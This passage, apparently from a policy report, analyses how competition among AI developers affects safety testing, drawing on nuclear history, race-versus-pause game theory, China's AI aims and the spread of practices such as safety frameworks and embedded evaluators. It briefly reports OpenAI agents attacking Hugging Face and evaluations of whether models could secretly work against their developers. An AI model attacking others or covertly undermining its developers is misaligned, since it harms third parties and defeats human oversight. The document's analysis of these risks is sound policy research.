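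Relations improved in the 1970s, but faults in existing weapons remained. In the mid-1970s, Sandia identified four American weapons that needed urgent attention. According to the National Security Archive, senior officials decided that more studies and gradual improvement were acceptable, since no accidental nuclear explosion had happened. The Defense Department accepted Sandia's recommendations in principle in 1979, but the same four weapons were still a concern in the 1980s. Rendall and colleagues describe people as similarly complacent about nuclear deterrence, trusting it because it hasn't failed yet.

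On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert, along with missiles that a recent treaty was due to eliminate. He also announced the withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons from land bases abroad and from ships. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar steps eight days later. Neither leader waited for a new treaty or for inspections. The end of the rivalry made this possible, but American officials also acted because they feared, after a failed coup in Moscow that August, that the Soviet government might lose control of its weapons.

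The rivalry affected the readiness of bombers more directly than the design of bombs. Strategic Air Command could put bombers in the air or bring them back within days, but making a bomb safer took years of work by people with the authority to insist on it. If AI is similar, easing competition might quickly lead developers to delay a release, but it wouldn't by itself fix a poor testing programme.

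### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A nuclear power can be secure without being ahead, because once it has enough weapons that can survive an attack, more add little to its security. An AI developer may see no similar point at which it can stop, especially if it believes the leader will keep pulling ahead.

Governments also hoped never to use their weapons, and taking bombers off alert saved money. AI developers earn money only when people use their products, so they lose revenue by holding a product back. But American AI developers all answer to the same government, which could impose a common rule on them, while nobody could impose one on the superpowers.

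AI is also harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. Satellites could count missile launchers, which made the arms limits of the 1970s possible. As The New Indian Express points out, a data center training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. However, Rendall and colleagues note that AI development has so far been less secret than the nuclear race was.

The nuclear laboratories could at least define the accident they wanted to prevent and test a bomb against it. But Sandia found in the 1970s that it couldn't predict how some weapons would behave in certain accidents. AI developers have no single physical test, like the one for one-point safety, that shows whether a particular kind of catastrophe can happen.

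## Is the race an independent cause, or a product of what people believe about AI?

The American missile build-up outlasted the mistaken belief that had helped to justify it. Beliefs may matter even more in AI, because nobody has yet built the superintelligent system that is supposedly the goal of the race. A developer that expects AI to become immensely powerful within a few years has a reason to race, but it may also have reasons to hurry that are unrelated to rivals. That expectation could then produce both intense races and risky choices even if competition had little effect, and easing competition would reduce risky choices less than the correlation suggests.

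In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose racing but set out two reasons for developing AI quickly that would appeal even to a company with no competitors. If AI could cure diseases and make everyone richer, people would benefit from having it sooner. And if researchers can learn to control advanced AI only by studying it, slowing down would also slow their safety research.

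### How beliefs can exaggerate the effect of competition

In statistics, a confounder is a factor that influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect. In a hypothetical set of 200 decisions about safety testing, half come from developers who strongly expect powerful AI soon, and these developers are also more likely to be in an intense race.

| Expectation of powerful AI soon | Race | Decisions | Thin testing |
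|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Intense | 80 | 60 (75%) |
| Strong | Calm | 20 | 13 (65%) |
| Weak | Intense | 20 | 7 (35%) |
| Weak | Calm | 80 | 20 (25%) |

An analyst who doesn't know what the developers expect sees thin testing in 67 of the 100 intense races and 33 of the 100 calm ones, a difference of 34 percentage points. But for developers with the same expectations, an intense race raises the rate of thin testing by only 10 points. Calming every intense race would therefore reduce thin testing there from 67 to 57 percent, not to 33.

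The error is just as serious when all four choices are considered together. Suppose each choice goes badly with the same probabilities as testing, and nothing else connects them. All four then go badly in 26 percent of the intense races and 4 percent of the calm ones. Calming the intense races would lower the 26 percent only to 14 percent.

This assumes that strong expectations affect testing directly. If they reduced testing only by making developers race, easing the race would remove their whole effect on testing. Expectations and the race are also hard to separate, because the intensity of the race depends partly on the prize, and the size of the prize is largely a matter of belief. Persuading a developer that coming second would be tolerable both changes its beliefs and eases the race.

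Expecting powerful AI soon might also make developers more careful. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence also imply that racing is extremely dangerous. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all said they expect human-level AI soon, and their companies received the best grades in the July 2026 safety index. Three large companies are weak evidence, but if expecting powerful AI does make developers more careful, an analyst who ignores that effect will underestimate the harm from competition.

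### Who thinks what

Competition can lower standards without anyone believing in superintelligence. The New York garages that passed dirty cars only wanted to keep their customers. Geoffrey Hinton's worry about Google and Microsoft was also about ordinary competition for a market. On this view, companies would still rush their products out even if everybody thought human-level AI was fifty years away. Lawfare similarly argues that military competition in AI has no finish line, because dangerous capabilities keep accumulating.

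Others think that expectations largely created the race, at least between states. The best-known is the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing America to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *When the chips are down*, a 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three others, traces how technology companies used that story, and a co-author summarises the paper in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. After ChatGPT, three ideas became popular among American officials: human-level AI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would dominate permanently.

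Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how much the case for racing depends on such ideas. It typically needs four assumptions:

1. Somebody can build artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon.
2. Controlling it while rivals don't would allow a state to dominate them.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gains that power.
4. Another state is already racing or probably will.

A government that rejects any one of these beliefs has much less reason to race, but a company that holds none of them can still want to start selling its product before a competitor does.

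Beliefs also played some role, judging by the order of events. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American concern in 2021 and 2022 about misuse of advanced AI in general turned into concern about China, including the possibility that China would reach AGI first. The United States imposed its broad chip controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT intensified the commercial race. But China had announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, so American officials did not invent the rivalry.

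Racing and beliefs about AI can also strengthen each other. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated talk of an AI race and an actual race as separate dangers, and warned of corner-cutting on safety. They thought the talk reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a limited number of researchers. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since warned that describing AI development as a race could be self-fulfilling.

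Beliefs about AI could drive the race in two ways. A belief that AGI is near attracts money, which speeds up progress and makes the belief more accurate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China. He then started a fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers and, according to Transformer, reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. Talk of a race can also prompt a rival to start racing. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant said that America's declared race for "global dominance" made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

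### A game in which beliefs decide

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, offer a simple way to test how much beliefs alone could matter. Most of them work at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Their paper has not been peer-reviewed.

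In their game, two states each choose whether to race or pause. If a state races and wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI. A state that pauses and still wins never loses control. The game has four parameters:

- Capability gap (Δ): how far ahead the leader is, starting from 0.
- Winner's advantage (W): how much a state loses by coming second. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W.
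- Cost of losing control (C): both states receive −C if the winner loses control. C can be greater than 1, which makes a catastrophe worse than winning is good.
- Uncertainty (σ): how poorly the gap predicts the winner. Roussel and colleagues describe this as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but somebody always wins in their formulas, so it works more like luck.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses gains 0.15 in capability, which raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent if the two states were level and σ is 0.1.

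The formulas give these expected payoffs for each of two level states:

| Beliefs | Both pause | Race while rival pauses | Pause while rival races | Both race | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, C = 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| W = 0.7, C = 1 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.40 | Both pause, or both race |
| W = 1, C = 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.06 | 0.13 | Both pause, or both race |
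| W = 1, C = 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

When W and C are both 1, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Preemption". If both states instead believe that the loser would keep 30 percent of the value of a safe win, neither gains by breaking a joint pause, even though there are still two states and neither is ahead. This is the paper's "Trust" outcome, so named because each state wants to pause only if it expects the other to. A joint pause also becomes stable if the states still believe the winner takes all but think the harm from losing control would be more than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Above about 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever its rival does, which the paper calls "Safe Harmony".

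The remaining outcome, "Subversion", occurs only when one state is ahead. With W = 1 and C = 2, a leader ahead by 0.2 pauses and the other state races to catch up. A New Indian Express column interprets Amodei's call for pacing in these terms, and correctly notes that Subversion ends when the trailing state becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. But the formulas also show how chip controls could help. If they widened the gap to 0.4, the trailing state would still race, but its chance of winning would fall from 38 to 8 percent, and the risk of catastrophe from 5.7 to 1.1 percent.

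Changing one state's beliefs reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than changing both states' beliefs. Roussel and colleagues assume that losing control would harm both states equally, and leave differing beliefs to later work. But suppose two evenly matched states both believe the winner takes the whole prize, and one puts the harm from losing control at 10 while the other puts it at 1. By the same formulas, the first state pauses and the second races. The risk of catastrophe is then 12 percent, compared with 15 percent if both race.

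The game also supports Katzke and Futerman's point that believing in powerful AI can lead states either to race or to pause. At W = 0.7 and C = 0.5, two evenly matched states race. If they come to believe that AI will be far more powerful than they thought, they might raise W to 1 and C to 2, which makes a joint pause stable.

These results depend on generous assumptions about pausing, that a paused state can still win and that its AI is then perfectly safe. If superintelligence remained dangerous after a pause, states would have less reason to pause. The game also can't show what governments believe. Roussel and colleagues cite polls, open letters and new safety institutes as signs that concern is growing, but public concern doesn't necessarily change what the people in power think, and Trump has since revoked one of their examples, President Biden's order on AI safety.

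### Is China racing towards AGI?

The public evidence suggests the Chinese government's main aim is to use AI throughout the economy. The government's most comprehensive plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which transformed economies without giving one country permanent control of the world.

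The Chinese government's actions fit these plans fairly well. It hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state effort to build AGI. A Chinese expert quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* said AGI interests some people in China but isn't driving Communist Party policy or most investment.

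Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Alibaba also rents out computing power, though, so its data centers could earn money even if superintelligence never arrived. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips, so they may be spending less than they want to.

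The Chinese state may still care more about AGI than it admits. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China told its leading AI researchers and executives to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. This suggests Beijing considers their knowledge valuable, but doesn't show what it wants to build. A secret AGI project would leave few public traces at first, though a very large one would need so many chips and so much power that it would be difficult to hide.

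China is therefore competing in AI, but there is little evidence that its government is racing to build superintelligence first. If it is not, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's fourth assumption is weak. The assumption could become true later, and Rendall and colleagues warn that Beijing may feel forced to race if it becomes convinced that Washington is racing.

### When American officials say the winner takes everything

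Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins plainly states a winner-take-all belief. The New Indian Express reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. Taken literally, both statements correspond to W = 1 in the Leuven game, the maximum value, at which a joint pause is hardest to sustain.

Americans who talk about an AI race usually don't claim that AI will give one country permanent dominance. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz saying that America "has to beat China" and the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell saying that "we want to win". Someone could say the same about steel or the Olympics, so these remarks show only that both parties see China as a rival.

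Even within the Trump administration, officials disagree about what winning means. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks has said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack" (American chips and software). That is a large market share, which a country can later lose. Trump's approval of H200 chip sales to China also makes little sense if a Chinese lead would be decisive.

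The winner of the race might not take everything. Rivals can copy, steal or independently discover AI methods, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out, and several developers might reach advanced AI at nearly the same time. DeepSeek's quick progress supports this. But if AI began to improve itself very rapidly, a lead of a few months might become decisive before rivals could copy anything. The belief that the winner would take everything therefore depends largely on the belief in a sudden takeoff.

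Talking about an AI race is also useful to people who may not believe there is one. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind their Chinese competitors. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned in 2024 that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official concluded that this was a sales pitch for government funding. A company that wants money or fewer rules has a reason to talk about a race whether or not there is one, so the amount of such talk is a poor measure of how strongly people believe in a race or how much competition exists.

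### Events that could separate the explanations

Google's release of Gemini 3 in November 2025 suggests that competition can speed up releases without any change in beliefs. Gemini 3 pushed OpenAI out of first place, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within weeks, but there is little sign that Gemini 3 changed how soon people expected AGI. The effects of beliefs and competition can't be separated in the case of DeepSeek's R1, because it made a rival seem closer and powerful AI seem cheaper at the same time.

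The Wire China reports that the hope of beating China to AGI shaped Biden's chip controls. It also reports that Trump's team, which took office in January 2025, was more sceptical about AGI but kept talking about a race that only one side could win. Resistance to regulation then grew, though it should have weakened if belief in AGI had been the main reason for it. The limits on chip sales loosened in several respects, as one would expect if fear of a Chinese AGI had motivated them. But the new officials also had different political views and closer ties to investors who wanted fewer rules, and either could explain both changes.

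Fear of losing control of AI rose in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, while the leading developers remained close rivals. When Amodei called for pacing that September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his proposal within 48 hours. The Leuven game predicts this shift towards joint restraint when players come to see losing control as more harmful. But Anthropic had already asked for a pause mechanism in June, and endorsing a proposal doesn't require a company to slow down. The New Indian Express notes that none of the three named a speed limit. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax", so these events evidently didn't change everyone's beliefs.

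Future events could provide better tests:

| Event | If competition drives the choices | If expectations drive them | If each strengthens the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| A close rival leaves the market and forecasts stay the same | Tests get longer and releases slow down | Little changes | A small improvement grows as investment and race talk decline |
| Progress stalls and the same rivals remain | Companies still rush their products | Developers change how much risk they take | Rushing declines gradually |
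| Credible inspections show that China isn't pursuing AGI | Companies behave much as before | The US government has less reason to resist a pause | Both governments gradually relax |

Without waiting for such events, researchers could compare developers that face the same rivals but expect different things from AI. Chinese companies would suit this comparison because some of their leaders talk about AGI while others mainly want to sell products. If both groups test equally little when competition increases, belief in AGI is probably not the reason. American developers could keep dated records of when their staff expect AGI and how much testing they plan for each model. If a company cut its planned tests after a rival's release while its forecasts stayed the same, competition would be the better explanation.

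## Which safety practices survive competition?

Competition can spread careful behaviour as well as discourage it, if developers benefit from being seen as careful. Dario Amodei calls this a "race to the top", and Anthropic's case for building frontier AI depends on it. If he is right, easing competition could also weaken an incentive for developers to make some safer choices.

### Recruits and customers

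Amodei describes three ways a careful developer can improve the rest of the industry. Rivals can adopt the safety techniques it publishes. They may have to match its practices to attract talented people. The careful developer's detailed reports on risk also help society oversee every developer. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's most specific evidence comes from hiring. Many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of one of its responsible practices. When they accept an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have said this. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media.

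This is plausible, because good researchers are scarce and can judge a developer's safety work better than most customers can. But Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies, and a company can be interested in X without adopting it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, likes the mechanism but suggests in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that candidates may praise X to fit in at Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much X matters to recruits.

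Whether this pressure leads a rival to adopt X depends on what X costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adopting X would win the rival ten researchers worth $20 million each, and that each week of delay to a release would cost the rival $100 million. The rival then gains from adopting X only if X delays the release by less than two weeks. The prospect of hiring those researchers might persuade it to publish a policy, but not to add two months of testing.

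Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September 2026 that there was "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right" and no need for industry-wide coordination, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). Earlier that month, he had argued that people will reject AI systems that don't act on their intentions, and that companies will face serious legal and financial consequences if their models cause harm. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he cited Meta's Muse model as an example, saying the company had delayed it by several months for more safety tests and security reviews.

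But customers have little reason to leave when the harm falls on other people, as it did with the New York car inspections. Meta's own history also weakens the argument somewhat. In August 2026 it agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of states that it had misled consumers about possible harm to children and teenagers. The states alleged that Meta had designed its platforms to be addictive, a fault that would keep customers rather than drive them away. Liability did cost Meta a great deal, but only after the alleged harm.

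### Four practices that spread

| Practice | Early adopter | Who followed | Has it lasted? | Delay to a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Anthropic, September 2023 | 11 other companies | Yes, with weaker promises | None from publishing one |
| System cards | OpenAI, including for GPT-4 in March 2023 | Most frontier developers | Yes, though some came late | None if the card can come later |
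| Stronger safeguards against biological misuse | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 | Apparently | Not disclosed |
| Outside testing before release | OpenAI, with GPT-4 | Anthropic, by 2024 | Yes, sometimes with less time | Days to weeks |

Safety frameworks first spread by imitation, since no law required them in 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, reports that 11 developers followed the first one to publish a framework. A framework takes little time to publish, but following it can delay a developer by months if a model's safeguards aren't ready. The commitment to accept such delays has weakened. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 version 3.0 dropped the firm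 promise to pause.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy survived by relying more on disclosure and less on a promise to stop. Anthropic (2026) said it was keeping what had worked and making its decisions more transparent. By July, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) had sections on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports.

Anthropic had already missed an earlier promise, made in 2023, to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. It released Claude Opus 4 at the third level in May 2025 without fully defining the fourth, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one said which capabilities would require the fourth level. But the original promise also covered detailed tests for warning signs, which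 the current policy left out.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defends such revisions in advance. He compares early frameworks to a rough first version of a product, released to find out what's wrong with it. He suggests that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they settle the questions they left open. Karnofsky joined Anthropic soon afterwards, but his argument is reasonable when a company makes a vague rule more precise. It does little to justify removing a rule because following it would be too burdensome.

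System cards have probably lasted because a developer can release a model first and write the card afterwards, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The safeguards against biological misuse include filters that block dangerous answers. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 after finding that the model might help novices make biological weapons, and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT Agent two months later. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic, but both companies had already planned for this danger in their frameworks, and their models may have become capable enough to pose it at about the same time. The filters run whenever people use the model, so most of their cost is computing power. Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay that they account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models.

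Developers also test for biological risk in different ways. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological tests, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. These tests are quick and the easiest to compare between companies, but they leave out much of what making a weapon involves. All three companies can therefore say they test for biological risk while doing quite different amounts of work.

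Outside testing has become broader. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the American and British governments tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet together in 2024, under voluntary agreements, and got it to give answers that its safeguards should have prevented. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers of o3 received the final release candidates. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. But METR had less time to test o3 than o1, so a safety practice can survive and spread even as developers allow less time for it.

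Much outside review now comes after a model's release, too late to delay it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR's *Featured Research* lists reviews of two of Anthropic's reports about the model's risks. METR published one review in March and the other, on the risk of models automating AI research, in May (METR, 2026).

### Embedded evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day, which makes this the fastest-spreading safety practice, at least as a promise.

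Anthropic's evaluators started within five weeks. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. The terms differ a good deal:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
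|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI approves which employees they can talk to | OpenAI decides on every request for more access |
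| Limits on publishing | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | Redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions, and nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that METR's work at OpenAI will be narrower than METR had proposed. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, likens to contract work. He still welcomes the programme because OpenAI chose credible evaluators when nobody was forcing it to.

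OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

Anthropic's example probably explains Altman's promise better than it explains what OpenAI did in November. By then OpenAI had also agreed to outside assessments in the White House Accord, and in the week of the announcement California sued it over loss of control of its models, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* ties the programme to the accord and, as Mowshowitz points out, doesn't mention Altman's promise.

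Anthropic's programme has weaknesses too. Anthropic originally sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and it still requires approval for reports by those with the least access, including SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing its claims about chemical and biological weapons. It is also paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, although the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter opposing such commercial ties.

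Amodei cites banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that banks accept supervisors only because the law makes them. He expects poorly paid evaluators to apply for jobs at the companies they assess, and well-paid ones to depend on those companies' money. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. Accenture seems unlikely to meet that standard. METR and Transluce take no payment for this work, which answers part of Karpf's objection, though their staff could still move to the companies later.

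Embedded evaluators barely delay developers, because releases don't have to wait for their reports. Their findings can still create pressure to slow development. In November 2026, after reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. NPR reports that this estimate led to calls for new regulation.

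### Do the practices that cost time disappear?

Practices that outsiders can see and that don't delay a release have generally lasted better than promises to stop. The voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the White House from July 2023 partly fit this pattern. *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a secondary source to be read with some caution, gives average compliance of 71 percent for sharing safety research and 17 percent for protecting model weights, the files someone would need to copy a model. Sharing research brings a company credit, while good security is expensive and mostly invisible. But average compliance was 62 percent for searching models for dangerous behaviour, even though that also takes time. Companies may also have scored badly on security because they don't want to describe their defences.

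Some developers accept delays. Meta says it postponed Muse, and Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making the next one more capable. Its CEO, Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The voluntary wait is at most about a quarter as long as the one he would accept if his rivals had to wait too.

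Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced its delay, WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. But investors may have been responding to Claude's commercial prospects. Amodei also wrote that Claude was helping Anthropic replace software it had bought from other companies, and Mynavi News reports that shares in several software companies fell after that remark.

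### Imitation and law

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei doesn't expect imitation to be enough to keep AI companies transparent. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, he wrote in June 2025 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted disclosure policies like Anthropic's, but that companies might lose their reasons for openness as models became more powerful.

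California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made some of these practices mandatory. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Developers had copied such practices from one another before the law, but that never ensured that reports came out by release. The law still lets each company largely decide what its framework says, so Anthropic was able to weaken its promise to pause when the law had been in force for less than two months. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small for a company with billions in revenue.

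New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

The European Union's rules go further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks. Developers that sign the code of practice also agree to use independent evaluators, with some exceptions. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, enough to rival the reward for launching early. It is too soon to tell whether the threat of fines will change any developer's launch schedule.

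Safety practices that spread by imitation may be easier to turn into law, because lawmakers would be requiring something that companies already do. GovAI notes that voluntary frameworks became a basis for regulation, including California's. Amodei now wants federal law to cover practices that companies seldom maintain voluntarily. Under his proposal, authorities could block the training or release of a model that fell short of the required standard, and developers would have to assess risks before training and internal use as well as before release. States could still go further in most areas, which would leave room for laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Mowshowitz agrees that states should keep this freedom and that companies should remain liable for the harm they cause.

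### Objections to the race to the top

Developers can copy lower standards too. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival is less careful. GovAI thinks Anthropic was right to be honest about promises it wouldn't keep, but worries that other companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Companies that haven't yet let in embedded evaluators could likewise copy OpenAI's more limited terms.

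Another objection is that a developer has to stay near the front for others to copy it, and so adds to the race. Amodei admits that a leader has more influence on other companies' safety practices but also speeds up the field. He replies that Anthropic has given up revenue and substantial parts of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy. Mowshowitz thinks that record is mixed. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still lead others to improve, though less powerfully. Whether Anthropic needs to lead therefore depends on how much influence it would lose by falling back a little, which Amodei doesn't estimate.

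Mowshowitz's more basic complaint is that Anthropic's "top" is "woefully inadequate". He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doesn't believe good engineering and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. If Mowshowitz is right, the industry could copy all of Anthropic's practices and still not be safe.

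## Why is it hard for one developer to slow down alone?

Anthropic's voluntary waiting period is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require. Behind the difference lies an argument that many people at frontier developers accept:

1. A developer that pauses alone loses its lead.
2. A less careful rival takes over the lead.
3. The total risk therefore doesn't fall, and may even rise.

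### Does the argument hold?

A developer that pauses can lose ground to rivals because leads in AI are short. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* mentions "a real competitive cost" of the company's own pause in September but gives no figure.

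A developer can protect its technical lead by holding back a release while it continues its research. But that does little to address one of Amodei's main worries, that AI is speeding up research on its own successors.

It is less clear that a more careless rival would take over. Anthropic has used this claim to justify building frontier AI. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, the company calls its strategy "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming anyway, careful developers should be at the front. Altman has also reportedly told employees that OpenAI must not give up ground to its rivals, according to Inc. Russia, which relays an article in The Information. Both companies may be right that they would lose business by pausing, but at most one of them can be more careful than the other.

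If Anthropic alone paused, the new leader would probably be OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which are only a little less careful, judging by the July 2026 safety index. The claim that pausing gives less careful developers the lead is more convincing if every American developer pauses and the Chinese ones don't, since the index's reviewers gave DeepSeek much lower grades.

Even if a less careful rival takes over, the total risk can fall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 27 percent. If one stops and the others don't change, it falls to 19 percent. It returns to 27 percent only if the risk from each of the other two rises to nearly 15 percent. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint leads its rivals to slow down too, and achieves about a quarter of what joint restraint would.

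The argument is strongest if all the danger comes from whichever developer first reaches some critical capability. The total risk then depends on how careful that developer is, and another developer pausing helps only if it gives the first one more time or less reason to hurry.

### Two games that give different advice

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by letting the other down, although both would gain by cooperating. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's:

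| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, face the same payoffs and each choose whether to race or hold back. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3 by holding back together. Even a sincere promise from B to hold back doesn't help, because A would still get more by racing.

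The players can avoid racing each other only if the payoffs change. If racing carries a penalty of more than 1, neither player gains by breaking a joint agreement to hold back. If the penalty is more than 2, holding back is better even when the rival races.

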